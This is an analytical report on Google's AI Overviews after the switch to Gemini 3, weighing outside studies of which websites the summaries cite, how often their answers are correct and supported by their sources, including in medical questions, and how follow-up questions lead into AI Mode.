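As of December 2026, Google does not disclose which model writes most AI Overviews. Stein's statement implies that Hydrogen does not write most of them, since Google uses it in AI Overviews only for the hardest questions. The last default model Google announced for AI Overviews was "Gemini 3", in January.

Google may still use Gemini 3 Flash for AI Overviews, or it may have switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash, Flash-Lite or a customized model it has never named. A small model would be more efficient, because AI Overviews have a huge audience and usually give short answers, but that doesn't show which one Google uses. AI Mode's default model isn't a reliable guide either, because Google says the two features may use different models.

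This uncertainty limits what outside studies can show about the January switch. A researcher who finds that AI Overviews cite different websites or make fewer mistakes in November than in February can date the change but cannot be sure that Google used the same model in both months.

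## Which websites the summaries cite since the switch

The model writes the fan-out searches, so replacing it can change which sites AI Overviews link to. The closest before-and-after evidence comes from SE Ranking, which was already tracking a fixed set of searches when Google made the switch. Its two studies amount to a natural experiment, and they show a large change in the sources cited. It is much less clear how much of that change Gemini 3 caused.

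### SE Ranking's three measurements

SE Ranking collected AI Overviews in the United States for 100,000 keywords, 5,000 in each of 20 subject areas such as insurance, pets and travel. It took a baseline on 5 January 2026 and measured again on 29 January, two days after the switch. *Gemini 3 impact on AI Overviews* (Deda, 2026) includes a third measurement from February but does not give its exact date.

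| Measure | 5 January | 29 January | February |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keywords with a summary | 60.85% | 55.21% | 59.73% |
| Summaries without sources | 0.11% | 10.63% | 1.27% |
| Average sources per summary | 11.55 | 12.1 | 15.22 |
| Domains cited | 89,262 | 14% fewer | 97,574 |
| January domains no longer cited | – | 46.3% | 42.4% |
| Concentration index | 1.0 | 1.22 | 1.44 |

A domain here means a whole website, such as youtube.com, no matter how many of its pages Google cites. SE Ranking counted only the sources in the panel to the right of a summary and left out links inside the text.

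The first study, published on 11 February, reported that Google was showing fewer summaries, that one in ten had no sources, and that the pool of cited sites had shrunk. Two weeks later, Deda reversed most of these findings.

### The bug that hid the sources

In early February, the SEO consultant Lily Ray posted screenshots of AI Overviews without any links. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Bug Removes Links & Citations* (2026) reported that Rajan Patel of Google replied on 4 February, "this is a bug and we're working on a fix." The bug had evidently begun by SE Ranking's second measurement, six days before that reply, because so many summaries already lacked sources.

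The bug could shrink SE Ranking's count of domains by hiding source lists. Fewer summaries appeared and a tenth of them lacked their panel, so the number of lists SE Ranking could examine fell 18%, from 60,498 to 49,339. A smaller set of lists contains fewer domains even if Google's preferences stay the same. Sites with only one or two links were the most likely to drop out of the count, since one hidden list could remove them. When the lists came back, the 14% fall in domains became a 9.3% rise.

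The drop in the number of summaries, which Deda attributes to the bug, also almost disappeared. A few differences remained. Sports and exercise keywords brought up a summary 71.8% of the time, down from 77.38% in early January. Summaries became more common for keywords that SEO software rates as hard to rank for, rising from 24.69% to 31.48% in one such band.

Deda suggests that the remaining 1.27% of summaries without sources, more than ten times the old rate, may be a new normal. That may be too pessimistic, because Xu and colleagues found at least one link in every AI Overview they collected in March and April. They used different searches, but they also extracted links from the summary itself, so some of the summaries that SE Ranking counted as having no sources may have had links in their text.

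The bug may also have misled BrightEdge, which sells SEO software. Its *AI Search Citations* measured how citations changed across five AI products, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, in the week of 1 February. Of the domains whose citations changed, 87% were cited less, and BrightEdge concluded that AI engines were becoming more selective. It did not mention that Google was failing to show some of its sources that week.

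AI Mode had a similar problem in September, showing fewer citations after subscribers got Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Google AI Mode Gemini 3.8 Flash Not Link / Citation Friendly?* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) showed answers with no links. *AI Mode on Gemini 3.8 Flash is showing fewer citations* (Fernandez, 2026) quotes Robby Stein's reply that this "isn't working as intended". A study of sources done within days of a new model's arrival can therefore pick up a fault that Google later fixes.

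### More sites and more concentration

With the bug mostly fixed, the average summary had 31.8% more sources than in early January. The increase appeared in all 20 subjects, from 6.1% in insurance to 75.9% in sports and exercise. The published averages imply that the total number of links grew by nearly 30%, from about 700,000 to 900,000, while the number of domains grew by only 9.3%. Most of the extra links therefore went to sites Google already cited or were repeat links to newly cited ones. Deda, however, interprets the increase as Gemini 3 drawing on a broader base of evidence.

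SE Ranking measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. The index adds up the squares of each site's share of the links, so large shares count for much more than small ones. It rose from 1.0 before the switch to 1.44 afterwards. On the scale SE Ranking appears to use, a single site with every link would score 100, a hundred sites with equal shares would score 1.0, and about 70 sites with equal shares would score 1.44.

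The number of sites cited and the concentration of links can rise together. Suppose Google shows 100 links, 10 to YouTube and one each to 90 other sites. If it then shows 150, with 20 to YouTube and one each to 130 other sites, the number of sites grows from 91 to 131, but YouTube's share also rises from 10% to 13.3% and the index from 1.9 to about 2.4.

YouTube also dominates the real index. Its 10.74% share of the links in February contributes 1.15 of the 1.44, while Reddit, in second place with 4.01%, adds only 0.16. Before the switch, YouTube's share must have been roughly 9% or less, or the index would have been above 1.0. The 44% increase in concentration therefore comes mostly from YouTube gaining one or two percentage points. Among the ten most-cited sites, only YouTube and Facebook increased their shares.

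Deda also reports that concentration rose in 15 of the 20 subjects. But the February values given for each subject are identical to those SE Ranking had published for 29 January, when the bug was active, so they cannot show what happened after the fix.

Turnover was heavy among less-cited domains. Of the domains cited on 5 January, 37,870 were no longer cited by February, while 46,182 new ones had appeared. Only one of the 500 most-cited domains disappeared, and no newcomer entered that group. Well-known sites could still lose their place in a single subject. Shopify, for example, fell from third most-cited domain for business keywords to outside the top ten. The combined share of 33 large media outlets fell from 2.17% to 2.03%.

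### Did Gemini 3 replace the sites?

Deda attributes the turnover to Gemini 3. The timing fits, but Google changed the default everywhere at once, so no comparable group of searches stayed on the old model. The turnover may also reflect other changes between early January and February, and more than three weeks of that period came before the switch. Ordinary rankings were also moving, and Search Engine Roundtable reported unusually strong volatility from 2 February.

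Some sites would have dropped out even without the switch. The switch could account for most of the 42.4 percentage points if 5% of domains normally drop out between two such dates, but for only about 7 points if 35% do. SE Ranking could have estimated the normal rate from data it also collected on 10 November and 13 December 2025, but it published no turnover figure for the period between those dates.

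*AI Citation drift*, from SISTRIX, another seller of SEO software, comes closest to filling the gap. It uses weekly snapshots of 82,619 prompts in six countries from 17 December 2025 to 8 April 2026. It reports that only about 5% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were new each week. (Its headline figure of 56% is for AI Mode.) For 53% of prompts, the domains did not change in 17 weeks, even though Google usually reworded the answer. Another 19% of prompts had 46% new domains each week.

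SISTRIX's 17 weeks include 27 January, when Google switched models, yet more than half of the prompts kept exactly the same domains throughout. That would be very unlikely if Gemini 3 had replaced sources for prompts in general, so the low ordinary turnover doesn't establish that the new model caused most of SE Ranking's losses. The 5% average is also puzzling, because the fast-changing 19% of prompts would alone bring it to almost 9% if every prompt counted equally.

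Other studies found far higher turnover in ordinary periods. The SEO software company Ahrefs followed 43,000 keywords for a month, and Linehan reports in *AI Overviews Change Every 2 Days (But Never Change Their Mind)* that 45.5% of the linked pages changed from one observation to the next. At that rate, a site with a single link would have a nearly even chance of being absent from the next observation even if the model stayed the same. This is similar to SE Ranking's first study, where about half of the domains with one or two links remained, compared with 81% of those with three.

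Even before Gemini 3 became the default, repeating a search could replace about two of every nine sources in an AI Overview. In a December 2025 study reported in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), researchers sent the same 100 queries to Google twice at the same moment. They compared the lists of sources using Jaccard similarity, the number of sources in both lists divided by the number of distinct sources across the two. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The average was 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.78 for ordinary results. With nine sources in each list, 0.66 means that about seven match.

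Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews for the same query on different days in March and April, after the switch. The average similarity was 0.157, and only 0.24% of the pairs had identical sets of links. The study used trending searches, which exaggerate how much the sources change because the news behind them was changing. But Google had announced no new model for AI Overviews during those weeks, so the sources can change a lot without a new model.

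In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) separated random variation from change over time in the sources cited by AI Mode and three chatbots. They asked the same questions on consecutive days and repeatedly within 24 hours. The similarity of the sources was 0.34 to 0.42 across days and 0.32 to 0.43 within a day, so waiting a day added almost nothing to the variation from asking again. AI Overviews may behave differently, but the same test would show how much of the turnover in sources that SE Ranking found was chance.

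These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. SISTRIX counts domains within an answer, Ahrefs counts pages, and SE Ranking counts a domain as lost only if it disappears from all 100,000 keywords. BrightEdge has published figures at both extremes. It found no change for 96.8% of domains in its February data, but estimated that about 40% of citations changed each week in its e-commerce sample in summer 2026. YouTube's share in that sample nearly doubled in 11 weeks, a much larger change than SE Ranking recorded around the switch.

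Another reason for care is that SE Ranking, SISTRIX, Ahrefs and BrightEdge all sell SEO tools, and several of them promote products for tracking AI citations in the same articles. Customers have more reason to buy such products if the cited sources keep changing. SISTRIX's finding that most AI Overviews hardly change is slightly more credible because it goes against this commercial interest.

The 42.4% loss of domains is weak evidence about Gemini 3 because chance could have produced much of it, particularly among sites with one or two links. The longer source lists are better evidence, since randomly swapping one site for another would not raise the average number of sources in every subject. But Google may have changed how many sources it displays at the same time as it changed the model.

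### How many cited pages rank in the top ten

Linehan (2026), in *38% of AI Overview Citations Pull From The Top 10*, examined 4 million links from AI Overviews for 863,000 keywords. About 38% of the linked pages appeared among the first ten ordinary search results for the same keyword. In July 2025, Ahrefs had put the figure at 76%.

Linehan suggests that Gemini 3 may be running more or broader fan-out searches, which is plausible because Google had promised the same for AI Mode. But between the two studies, Ahrefs also improved its method of extracting links and began finding some it had previously missed. If the missed links ranked lower on average, the original 76% was too high. For this reason, Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overview Citations From Top-Ranking Pages Drop Sharply* says the two datasets are not directly comparable, even though its headline reports a drop.

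BrightEdge's *AI Overviews at the One-Year Mark* gives a stronger reason for doubt. It put the overlap at 16.6% in July 2025, while Ahrefs put it at 76% for the same month. That gap is larger than the whole fall Ahrefs found between 2025 and 2026. BrightEdge's monthly figures barely moved from February to July 2025. It published its "about 17%" in February 2026, but the monthly series ends before Gemini 3 existed.

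| Study | Data from | What it compared | Cited sources in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---:|
| BrightEdge | July 2025 | Sources and organic results | 16.6% |
| Linehan, earlier Ahrefs study | July 2025 | Pages, older extraction method | 76% |
| Deda | February 2026 | Sources in the right-hand panel | 19% |
| Linehan | Published March 2026 | Pages, newer extraction method | 38% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Domains, trending searches | 48% |

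Matching domains gives a higher figure than matching pages, because a summary can cite one Wikipedia article while the results list another. The figure also depends on what counts as a result. Linehan's 38% counts features such as video boxes and advertisements, though the figure for ordinary links alone was nearly the same, 37.1%.

The overlap between cited pages and top search results can also be given as a percentage of either group. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five results. Its counts imply that only 27% of the pages cited in AI Overviews came from the top five, because the summaries had many more sources.

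Search Engine Journal also lists a BrightEdge figure of 54% from autumn 2025 before the later 17%, but the two figures are consistent with no decline. BrightEdge described the 54% as cited pages that "also rank organically", apparently at any position, and its later report put 53.1% of sources somewhere in the top 100 in July 2025.

None of these studies used a single method to measure overlap both immediately before and immediately after 27 January. All the figures except the older one from Ahrefs put more than half of the cited sources outside the top ten. Many of those sources are YouTube videos. Linehan found that YouTube supplied 18.2% of the cited pages that did not rank in the top 100.

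### Whether the cited sites are more credible

Xu and colleagues could not find 29.8% of the cited domains on the first page of search results, but these domains were slightly more credible than the ones that did appear there. Social media and other platforms without strong editorial control accounted for 3.4% of links to the absent domains, compared with 18.5% of links to the others.

Xu and colleagues scored domains from 0 to 1 with a measure that combines several expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.0, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. When they compared all the scored links, AI Overviews averaged 0.732 and the first page 0.611. But that page contained about 32 links, and half of them led to social media, video sites and forums. The advantage changed when they compared AI Overviews with only the results near the top:

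| Search results compared | AI Overview sources | Search results |
|---|---:|---:|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The AI Overview scores vary slightly because each row includes only searches with scored links on both sides. The top three results were a little more credible than the summary's sources, and the top five were nearly equal to them. The difference was large only for the whole page. Someone who normally opens the first or second result therefore gets no better sources from the summary, though someone who scrolls to the bottom might.

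The scores cover 60.4% of the AI Overview links and 48.6% of the first-page links. The comparison also depends on the rating system. AI Overviews scored higher on two alternative ratings, but both draw on sources that went into the main score. A third, based on how sites link to one another, showed no significant difference.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found less favorable results for AI Overviews on questions about members of the US Congress and their defeated opponents. Of the rated sources in AI Overviews, 11.4% had medium or low credibility, compared with 10.6% in ordinary results. AI Overviews also cited government sites less often. The difference in credibility is small, only about half of the sources had ratings, and the data come from before the switch. The ordinary results, about nine per query, also left out much of the social media that lowered the first-page average in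 the Washington University study.

In medicine, *Does the Citation Matter?* compared AI Overviews with the top five results and found that the summaries cited more commercial health publishers. Academic health systems and government health services appeared more often in the ordinary results. A commercial site can still give correct advice, so the type of publisher is only an indirect sign of quality.

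## How accurate the answers are and whether their sources support them

An AI Overview that cites reputable sources can still be wrong or unsupported, because the model can misinterpret a reliable page or add something that none of its sources contain. Checking an AI Overview therefore means checking both whether the answer is true and whether the cited pages support it.

An AI Overview can be accurate without support from its sources. For example, it could correctly advise mowing a weedy lawn less closely but link only to pages about weedkillers, which wouldn't let readers confirm the advice. An overview can also repeat a false claim that its source does support. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, with Germain in first place. A day later, Google named Germain as the leading hot-dog eater among tech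 journalists and cited the championship, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

### What the Oumi test found

The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that makes software for building AI models, to test whether AI Overviews are accurate and whether their sources support them. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Each question has a single answer that should not change over time.

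Oumi ran the questions through Google in October 2025, when AI Overviews used the Gemini 2 generation, and again in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3 (probably the Flash version). The share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%. But the Times also reported that, among the correct answers, the share whose sources didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

Webb (2026) describes the method in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. A program searched Google in an automated browser, expanded the AI Overview, took a screenshot and converted the image to text. If no overview appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. It then collected the passages the overview linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared each answer with the one in SimpleQA, and Oumi's model, HallOumi++, judged whether the passages supported each sentence.

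The standard for support was much stricter than the one for correctness. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question properly, even if it added false claims. It counted as fully supported only if the cited passages backed every claim in it.

The Times described two wrong answers. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. None of the three linked pages settled the date. A Facebook post by Marley's daughter did not mention it, a travel blog was inexact, and the Wikipedia article contained both years. The other answer contradicted the website it linked to. Google said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but the hall's website lists him among its 165 inductees.

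### How the percentages fit together

Oumi calls an overview "trustworthy" if it is both correct and fully supported. Only 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews it judged met that standard:

| Result in February 2026 | Overviews | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct and fully supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |
| Total | 1,609 | 100% |

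Of the 1,472 correct overviews, 842 (57%) contained an unsupported claim, close to the 56% reported in the Times. If 91% of answers are correct and a little over half of those lack full support, about 39% of all answers are both correct and fully supported. Most of the overviews that failed Oumi's combined test therefore answered the question correctly.

The total of 1,609 is much smaller than the 4,326 searches in news reports, which is the size of the whole question set. Oumi kept only overviews whose links all led to particular passages that its program could find. The comparison between models that Webb presents is smaller still, with 158 questions that Oumi could judge in both rounds:

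| Result for the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

In this table, 37% and 56% are shares of all answers, but the Times presented them as shares of correct answers. The shares of correct answers would be about 42% and 60%, a change in the same direction.

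On these 158 questions, the evidence that sources support the answers less well is stronger than the evidence that the answers are more accurate. About eight fewer answers were wrong, which could be chance. About 30 more answers were correct but included an unsupported claim, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The rise from 85% to 91% would be more convincing if it came from larger samples, but Webb does not say how many overviews the October figure is based on.

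Webb suggests that models designed to reason at length may add more unsupported material. Longer answers could have the same effect, since each extra sentence could fail the test, but Webb does not compare the length of the two models' answers. The bug that hid some source lists in early February may also have affected which overviews Oumi could judge.

### Google's objections

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times, "This study has serious holes." Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions don't reflect what people search for. In a statement quoted in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026), the company also complained that the study "uses one AI to grade another".

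In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), who created SimpleQA, estimated that about 3% of its questions are faulty. They had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and found real problems with 2.8%, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagreed. If every faulty question had caused Oumi to mark a good answer wrong, Google's true error rate in February would have been about 6% instead of 9%.

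The problem may be larger than that. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner set of 1,000 questions that Google researchers built. When they checked for ambiguous questions and conflicting sources, they removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%. But they had already favored questions that leading AI models got wrong, which are more likely to have faulty reference answers, so the 12% probably overstates the problem in the original set.

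Oumi replied that Gemini models score about the same on both sets, within about three percentage points. Haas and colleagues also report similar scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.1 on the original set and 55.6 on the new one. (The score combines how many questions a model gets right with how often it is right when it attempts an answer.) However, correcting or removing faulty questions raised the score from 54.0 to 58.4. It fell back to 55.6 when the researchers dropped 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, to keep the test difficult. The similar scores therefore don't show that faulty questions had little effect.

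The faults can't easily explain the improvement between October and February, though, because Oumi used the same reference answers both times.

Google's point about unrepresentative questions is also partly right. OpenAI kept a question only if at least one of four answers from its own models was wrong, so the set is harder than a random collection of facts. It is also repetitive, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Ortiz that Google's objection was "somewhat valid", but that outside tests are still essential because a company has a conflict of interest when it evaluates itself.

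Ordinary searches might not give Google a better result. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that SimpleQA was designed to test what a model remembers without a search engine. Many of the questions are easier with one, since Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of them. In Google's own test, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and the company said that AI Overviews do better because they draw on Search. A typical AI Overview also answers a broader question than those in SimpleQA and may need to weigh several pages that disagree.

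### The limits of Oumi's method

Google's objection to an AI judge applies more to judging whether sources support an answer than to judging whether the answer is correct. To judge correctness, GPT-5 only had to compare an overview with a known answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 answers that another OpenAI model had graded in this way and disagreed with only two of the grades. But Haas and colleagues found that such grading becomes less consistent when an answer adds extra information, which AI Overviews often do, or gives an approximate number.

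Judging support is harder because the model has to decide whether a passage implies a claim. Webb accepts that judge models make mistakes but argues that researchers can measure and allow for them. To do this, Oumi checked HallOumi's judgments on 25 accurate overviews by hand and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. This sample is a narrow basis for estimating the error rate across 1,609 overviews, particularly since it contained no inaccurate ones. Webb gives no margin of error for the main results. Oumi also has a commercial interest in them, as the same post promotes its platform for building models like HallOumi.

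Oumi also could not see what text Google had given Gemini, so it assumed that the model received the linked passages and the title and address of each page. If Gemini could read the rest of each page, or pages that the overview did not cite, some claims that Oumi counted as unsupported did have a source. The result is still relevant to readers who want to check an answer, because Google directs them to the linked passages.

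Oumi searched again when no overview appeared, which may have made the results slightly worse by including some answers that Google would usually have withheld for lack of confidence in them.

### Does Google give millions of wrong answers an hour?

The Times calculated that AI Overviews produce tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. That figure depends on three assumptions:

- Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or 571 million an hour.
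- A large share of those searches show an AI Overview.
- Overviews for ordinary searches are wrong as often as those for SimpleQA questions, about 9% of the time.

The Times took the number of searches from Google, but the other two assumptions are much less certain. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of all searches show an overview and arrived at 616 million wrong answers a day, or about 26 million an hour. Measured rates from actual searches are lower. The table shows how the estimate changes:

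| Searches with an AI Overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | 9% | 51 million |
| 50%, assumed by Chandler | 9% | 26 million |
| 18%, Pew's panel in March 2025 | 9% | 9 million |
| 13.7%, trending searches in spring 2026 | 9% | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 3% | 2 million |

At a 9% error rate, AI Overviews would have to appear on about 39% of all searches to produce 20 million wrong answers an hour. "Tens of millions" is therefore probably too high unless overviews are much more common than in these samples. "Millions" is easier to defend, because even if only 13.7% of searches showed an overview, the total would fall below a million an hour only if the error rate were under 1.3%.

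Nobody outside Google knows the error rate for the real mix of searches. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology complained to Ortiz that Google disputed Oumi's study without publishing comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data. Oumi did not test ordinary search results. The Decoder notes that websites contain mistakes too, so the total does not show whether people get more false information with AI Overviews than without them.

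### The Washington University check of 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues examined support on a larger scale, using the AI Overviews they collected for trending searches in March and April 2026. They did not test whether the answers were true. An AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, divided each overview into separate facts, about 13 on average, and compared each fact with the full text of the pages the overview cited. It assigned one of five labels:

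| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, as a cited page confirms |
| Vague | 4.4% | The Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., which the cited pages only suggest |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024, but cited pages disagree on the year |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a cited page describes a loop around it without entering orbit |
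| Omitted | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS, which no cited page mentions |

If clear and vague claims both count as supported, 89.0% of claims are supported. The remaining 11.0% could still be true. For example, Coachella tickets may well have been on sale through AXS, but a reader could not learn that from the cited pages. The 2.7% of claims that a source contradicts are more worrying, although the source could be wrong in some of those cases.

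Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model's verdict was more favorable than the reviewers thought it should be. When finding claims to check, the model missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of 100 overviews, so the study's results don't cover those facts.

The method may account for part of the 11.0% of claims rated unsupported. The researchers did not read cited pages on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, so a claim that came from a video would appear unsupported. More than half of the unsupported claims were in overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That is a lower limit, since the pages are unlikely to support them all.

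Weather searches also distorted the results. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because people were searching for forecasts. Google can take the temperature from a live feed, and the temperature had changed by the time the researchers downloaded the cited weather page hours or days later. Searches about school closings had the same problem. Once Xu and colleagues excluded searches for such live information from the other low-scoring topics, the support rate was between 85.9% and 94.8% in every category except climate.

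### Why Oumi found less support

Oumi found support for 67% of claims, compared with 89.0% in the Washington University study. One difference is that the Washington University study used trending topics, such as news stories and sports events, which many pages cover. Oumi used SimpleQA questions about obscure facts that may appear on only a few pages.

The studies also checked claims against different amounts of text. Oumi used only the passages that Google linked to. Xu and colleagues gave their model the full text of every cited page, so it could find support anywhere on those pages. This is fairer to Google if Gemini read the full pages, but it can overstate how easily a reader can check a claim. The average overview had eight sources, and few people would read them all to confirm one sentence.

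The share of claims found to be supported also depends on how much text counts as one claim. According to Webb, Oumi judged support sentence by sentence and counted about three claims per overview. Suppose a sentence gives a museum's opening date, its city and its former owner, and the sources confirm everything but the date. The sentence as a whole would count as one unsupported claim, but splitting it into separate facts would give two supported claims and one unsupported claim.

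No one has applied both methods to the same overviews, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap each difference explains. The gap nearly disappears for whole answers. Sources supported every claim in 41.9% of the overviews in the Washington University study, close to the 39% in Oumi's test that were both correct and fully supported. The Washington University overviews had more claims, which gave each one more chances to include an unsupported claim. Still, half of them had support for at least 93% of their claims.

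### Medical questions

*Does the Citation Matter?*, an audit of medical AI Overviews by researchers at Northwestern University, reported the lowest support rate. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Google returned an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. Half of the questions had 31 words or more, which is longer than an ordinary search.

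The researchers used a public version of HallOumi to check whether the cited pages supported each statement. Of the 24,060 statements in the overviews, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Many others were headings or conversational remarks, or cited a page the researchers could not read. That left 12,175 statements, of which HallOumi classified 47.1% as supported. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

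HallOumi was too strict, however. Human reviewers disagreed with it on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those they found support that it had missed. After correcting for these errors, the researchers estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements had support, with an uncertainty range of 45.3% to 68.6%. HallOumi's errors are also a reason to be cautious about Oumi's 67%, although Oumi used a newer version of the model.

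Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found support for 94.8% of health claims, their highest rate for any topic. They checked only 74 overviews for trending health searches, and compared each claim with all the pages the overview cited. The medical audit used much more complicated questions and counted a statement as supported only if the pages cited for that statement backed it up. Its results apply better to people who describe symptoms at length than to people who look up a disease in the news.

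| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | *Does the Citation Matter?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of searches | February 2026 | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | Obscure facts | Trending searches | Detailed health questions |
| Compared with | Linked passages | Full text of all cited pages | Pages cited for the statement |
| Claims checked | 4,876 | 98,020 | 12,175 |
| Supported | 67% | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

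Because the questions and methods differ so much, the table does not show that support improved in spring and then collapsed by September.

The Northwestern researchers scored the medical answers using criteria that physicians had written for each HealthBench question. An answer might gain seven points for explaining that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded the answers. In a separate sample, its grades matched physicians' grades slightly more often than the physicians' grades matched one another.

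The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points and stated errors for only 11%, so the accuracy score does not mean that nearly half of the answers were wrong. The researchers note that HealthBench's criteria assume somewhat longer answers than AI Overviews usually give, which may have lowered the scores.

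Some errors were still serious. For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of these overviews made at least one such claim. Google did better with emergencies, directing people to care with appropriate urgency in all but about 21 of 413 cases (94.9%).

AI Overviews also lacked citations more often for questions the researchers classed as high risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). Longer questions explain part of this difference. Among shorter questions, overviews without citations were rarer and less concentrated in the high-risk group.

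### Whether better citations went with better answers

In the medical audit, overviews with a larger share of supported statements were not noticeably more accurate or complete. The correlation between that share and an overview's combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. For shorter questions alone, the correlation was 0.06, which is still very weak. Overviews without any citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations.

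The quality of the cited pages made little difference either. Overviews scored slightly higher when their sources did better on a checklist that includes whether a page has a qualified author or reviewer, with a correlation of 0.10. For another checklist, which includes dates and funding disclosure, the correlation was −0.05. Xu and colleagues similarly found that the credibility of sources had little relation to whether they supported the claims.

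One possible explanation is that Gemini answers medical questions largely from what it learned in training. It may also write an answer first and then look for pages that support it, which would fit Google's extra search for supporting pages. The researchers could not test either explanation because that would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without search.

The scoring may also have hidden a relationship between source support and accuracy. Most of the lost points were for omissions, and an overview can leave out most of what a physician would want included even when its sources support every statement in it. Mistakes by the two AI graders would further weaken any correlation. The audit is therefore good evidence that well-supported medical overviews are no more complete than others, but weaker evidence about whether supported statements are more likely to be true.

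Oumi's data allow a rough comparison of accuracy and source support in short factual answers. Sources supported about 68% of the claims in correct overviews and about half of those in incorrect ones. However, source support was a poor guide to whether any single answer was correct, because more than half of the correct overviews also contained an unsupported claim.

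## What happens when someone asks a follow-up question

Someone who doubts an AI Overview or wants more information can open its links or start another search. Since 27 January 2026, they can also type a follow-up question under the summary and continue in AI Mode.

### The steps on a phone

Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* lists the steps. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bad News* (2026) and Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview summaries now let you ask follow-up questions on mobile* add what the screens looked like at launch:

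1. The results page opens with the first part of the summary, a "Show more" button and the ordinary results further down.
2. Tapping "Show more" brings up the full summary on a screen that covers the results. It has a text box reading "Ask anything" and a small X in the top right corner.
3. Typing a question in the box opens AI Mode, which answers it as part of a conversation.
4. The Close button, or a long press and a swipe inward from either side, brings back the results page with the AI Overview.

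Reports disagreed about the second step. Li wrote that "Show more" itself took people to AI Mode's chat interface, and Schwartz, in *Google tests pushing searchers from AI Overviews with follow up questions*, had described a December test similarly. But according to Google, "Show more" opens only a longer summary, or "detailed view", and typing a question starts the AI Mode conversation. Android Authority described the same sequence on launch day.

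The longer summary is easy to mistake for AI Mode because it hides the results and includes a chat box. Google had also tried a version that did go straight to AI Mode. In October 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Test* showed "Show more" opening AI Mode without displaying the rest of the summary or its row of cited pages. When Google reports user totals for AI Mode, it does not specify whether opening the longer summary counts.

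On desktop computers, AI Overviews already had a button near the bottom labeled "Dive deeper in AI Mode". People using it had to open AI Mode before asking their question, whereas the new box on phones lets them ask first. Android Authority called the box "a bit quicker", which seems fair.

### What keeping the context means

Suppose a gardener searches for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", and the summary suggests pulling the weeds by hand, using a weedkiller or mowing less closely. The gardener then types "which of those is safe with a dog?" As a new search, this question would be unclear, because "those" could be plants, toys or foods. AI Mode keeps the context of the first search, so it can interpret "those" as the weed treatments.

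Conversational search systems often rewrite a follow-up as a complete question, such as "which lawn weed treatments are safe for dogs?", and search for that. Google has not explained whether AI Mode works this way.

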